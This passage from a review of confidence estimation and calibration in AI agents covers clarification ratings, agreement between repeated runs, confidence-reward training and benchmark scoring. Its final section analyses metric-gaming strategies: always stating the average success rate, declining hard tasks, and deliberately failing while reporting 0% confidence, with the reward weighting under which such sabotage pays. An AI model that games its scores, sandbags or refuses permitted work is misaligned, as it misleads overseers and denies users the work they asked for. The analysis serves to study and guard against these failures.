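Matsnev therefore had agents rate, before carrying out each action, how incomplete the request was and how likely the action was to help. If the incompleteness rating reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev removed details from about half the tasks in a shopping benchmark and a household benchmark, then compared this method with a prompt that asked for a single confidence rating. The five models tested included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp.

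Separating the two ratings raised average F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of unclear requests it caught.

These gains look smaller beside a simple baseline. If half the requests are unclear, an agent that always asks for clarification has an F1 of 0.67. The new method only matches that on household tasks and falls well short of it on shopping tasks. Accuracy in deciding whether to ask is more informative, because always asking scores only 50%. The method averaged 68% on household tasks, a real improvement, but 49% on shopping tasks.

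The models also varied. On household tasks, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were necessary, but it missed about half of the unclear requests. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 decided correctly 72% of the time, far more often than the other models.

The extra ratings may reduce task success. Across all five models and five benchmarks, average success fell from 28.6% with the single rating to 27.0% with the two ratings. Matsnev suggests that the model spends part of its limited reasoning on judging the request instead of doing the task, and argues that developers should train models to make this judgment, citing as evidence a 2025 system called SAGE-Agent, in which training raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

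### What rescaling can repair

The easiest way to improve calibration is to adjust an agent's confidence percentages after it states them, as Kaddour and colleagues did with GPT-5.2-Codex's ratings. This normally doesn't change how the runs rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

When errors do serious harm, a user who followed GPT-5.2-Codex's corrected ratings would reject almost all of its work. This would prevent harm, but the user would also reject most of the roughly one-third of the work that succeeded.

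A separate correction for each kind of task can also improve how confidence ratings rank different kinds of task. If a company knows that its agent succeeds on 95% of seat changes and 65% of refunds, it can raise the agent's confidence ratings for seat changes and lower them for refunds. But two runs of the same task still get the same correction, so it can't help distinguish that task's successful runs from its failed ones.

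Corrections also depend on which tasks the data came from. Claude Opus 4.5 needed almost no correction on GAIA, so a correction based on those results would have left nearly all of its 37-point error in code review.

### When repeated runs agree

Another approach is to run the agent several times and treat agreement between its answers as confidence. If four of five runs give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. This doesn't require access to the model's internals or rely on the agent's assessment of its own work.

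Two examples from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show where asking a model the same question repeatedly works and where it fails. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it gave three different dates, all wrong, so the disagreement would have warned a user. They also asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct answer is 1, so even the most common answer was wrong.

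Agreement can reveal only the errors that change from run to run. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right every time, gives the same wrong answer every time on 15, and varies on the other 25. If its confidence is based on agreement, it will be less confident on the 25 unstable tasks but 100% confident on the other 75, of which only 80% are right. If each right answer gains $10 and each wrong one loses $90, acting on those 75 would lose $750.

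Greater consistency therefore makes this method less informative. If an agent has perfect outcome consistency and repeats the same wrong answers, its runs agree on every task, so agreement has an AUROC of 0.5. In the ShellBench results, the most accurate models' failures occurred more consistently on the same tasks than weaker models' failures did. If the most accurate models also repeat the same mistakes, agreement between runs will be least useful for the best agents, and users will need other evidence, such as a test, a different model or a person.

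Running a task five times also costs about five times as much as running it once, and for work such as refunds the agent would need a copy of the database for the trial runs.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training could in principle improve both calibration and discrimination, because it can change what the model detects. Hathidara cites RLCR, a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues that used the Brier score to reward a model's confidence in single answers, and extends the idea to the outcome of a whole run.

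The exact form of the reward may matter less than having one. In a separate experiment on recorded shopping runs, Hathidara compared six ways of rewarding confidence. All six produced an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a confidence reward. One of the six used the plain gap between confidence and outcome, which encourages exaggeration. AUROC doesn't measure exaggeration, so this result doesn't show that this reward is safe.

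Tests matter too, because developers train models to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations (plausible but false statements) begin in pretraining, when a model learns from a large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

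Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the decision rule, that sets the loss c to zero, so the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

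GAIA's marking works this way. An agent that reports that it couldn't find the answer scores the same as one that makes it up.

Penalizing errors discourages guessing. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the penalty openly in the test and adding it to existing benchmarks, because few developers would use new ones. Varying the penalty would show whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises, which the agents in Liu and colleagues' study largely failed to do.

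OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. This works only if the model can tell which questions those are. If wrong answers carried a high penalty, a model that was 70% sure of every answer would decline every question, including the 70% it would have got right.

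### Scoring well without being useful

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could improve reliability scores without fixing the failures behind them. The simplest way is to have the agent state its average success rate every time, as agent A does. Reporting within-task AUROC alongside calibration would expose this tactic.

An agent can also decline anything difficult. Chen and colleagues showed this risk by selecting a scaffold only for how well the agent abandoned impossible tasks. On new retail tasks, the agent's score for abandoning impossible tasks stayed at 25%, while its success on possible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A scaffold selected for both measures kept the 59.4% success rate. In another test, the scaffold itself wrote the notice abandoning the task, so a simple count would have credited the agent with 53 of 64 correct decisions when it had made none of them.

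The best protection is to score every task by its value, with b for a success, −c for an error, and a deduction for the delay or the human's time when the agent declines. An agent that refuses everything or guesses recklessly then scores poorly.

The most troubling strategy is to state 0% confidence and fail on purpose, which gives the agent a perfect Brier score. Asking for confidence after the run doesn't remove the incentive, because an agent that sabotaged its work can still correctly report 0%.

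Whether an agent gains from sabotage depends on how much the training rewards success. Suppose a success earns 1 point and the confidence reward has weight w. An honest attempt with probability p of success earns p + w[1 − p(1 − p)] on average, and a deliberate failure earns w. The honest attempt is better whenever w(1 − p) is less than 1. With equal weights, as in Hathidara's main experiment, an honest attempt earns more on average if there is any chance of success, and the trained agents succeeded about as often as before. But if the confidence reward counted five times as much as success, an agent would earn more by deliberately failing any task where its chance of success was below 80%.
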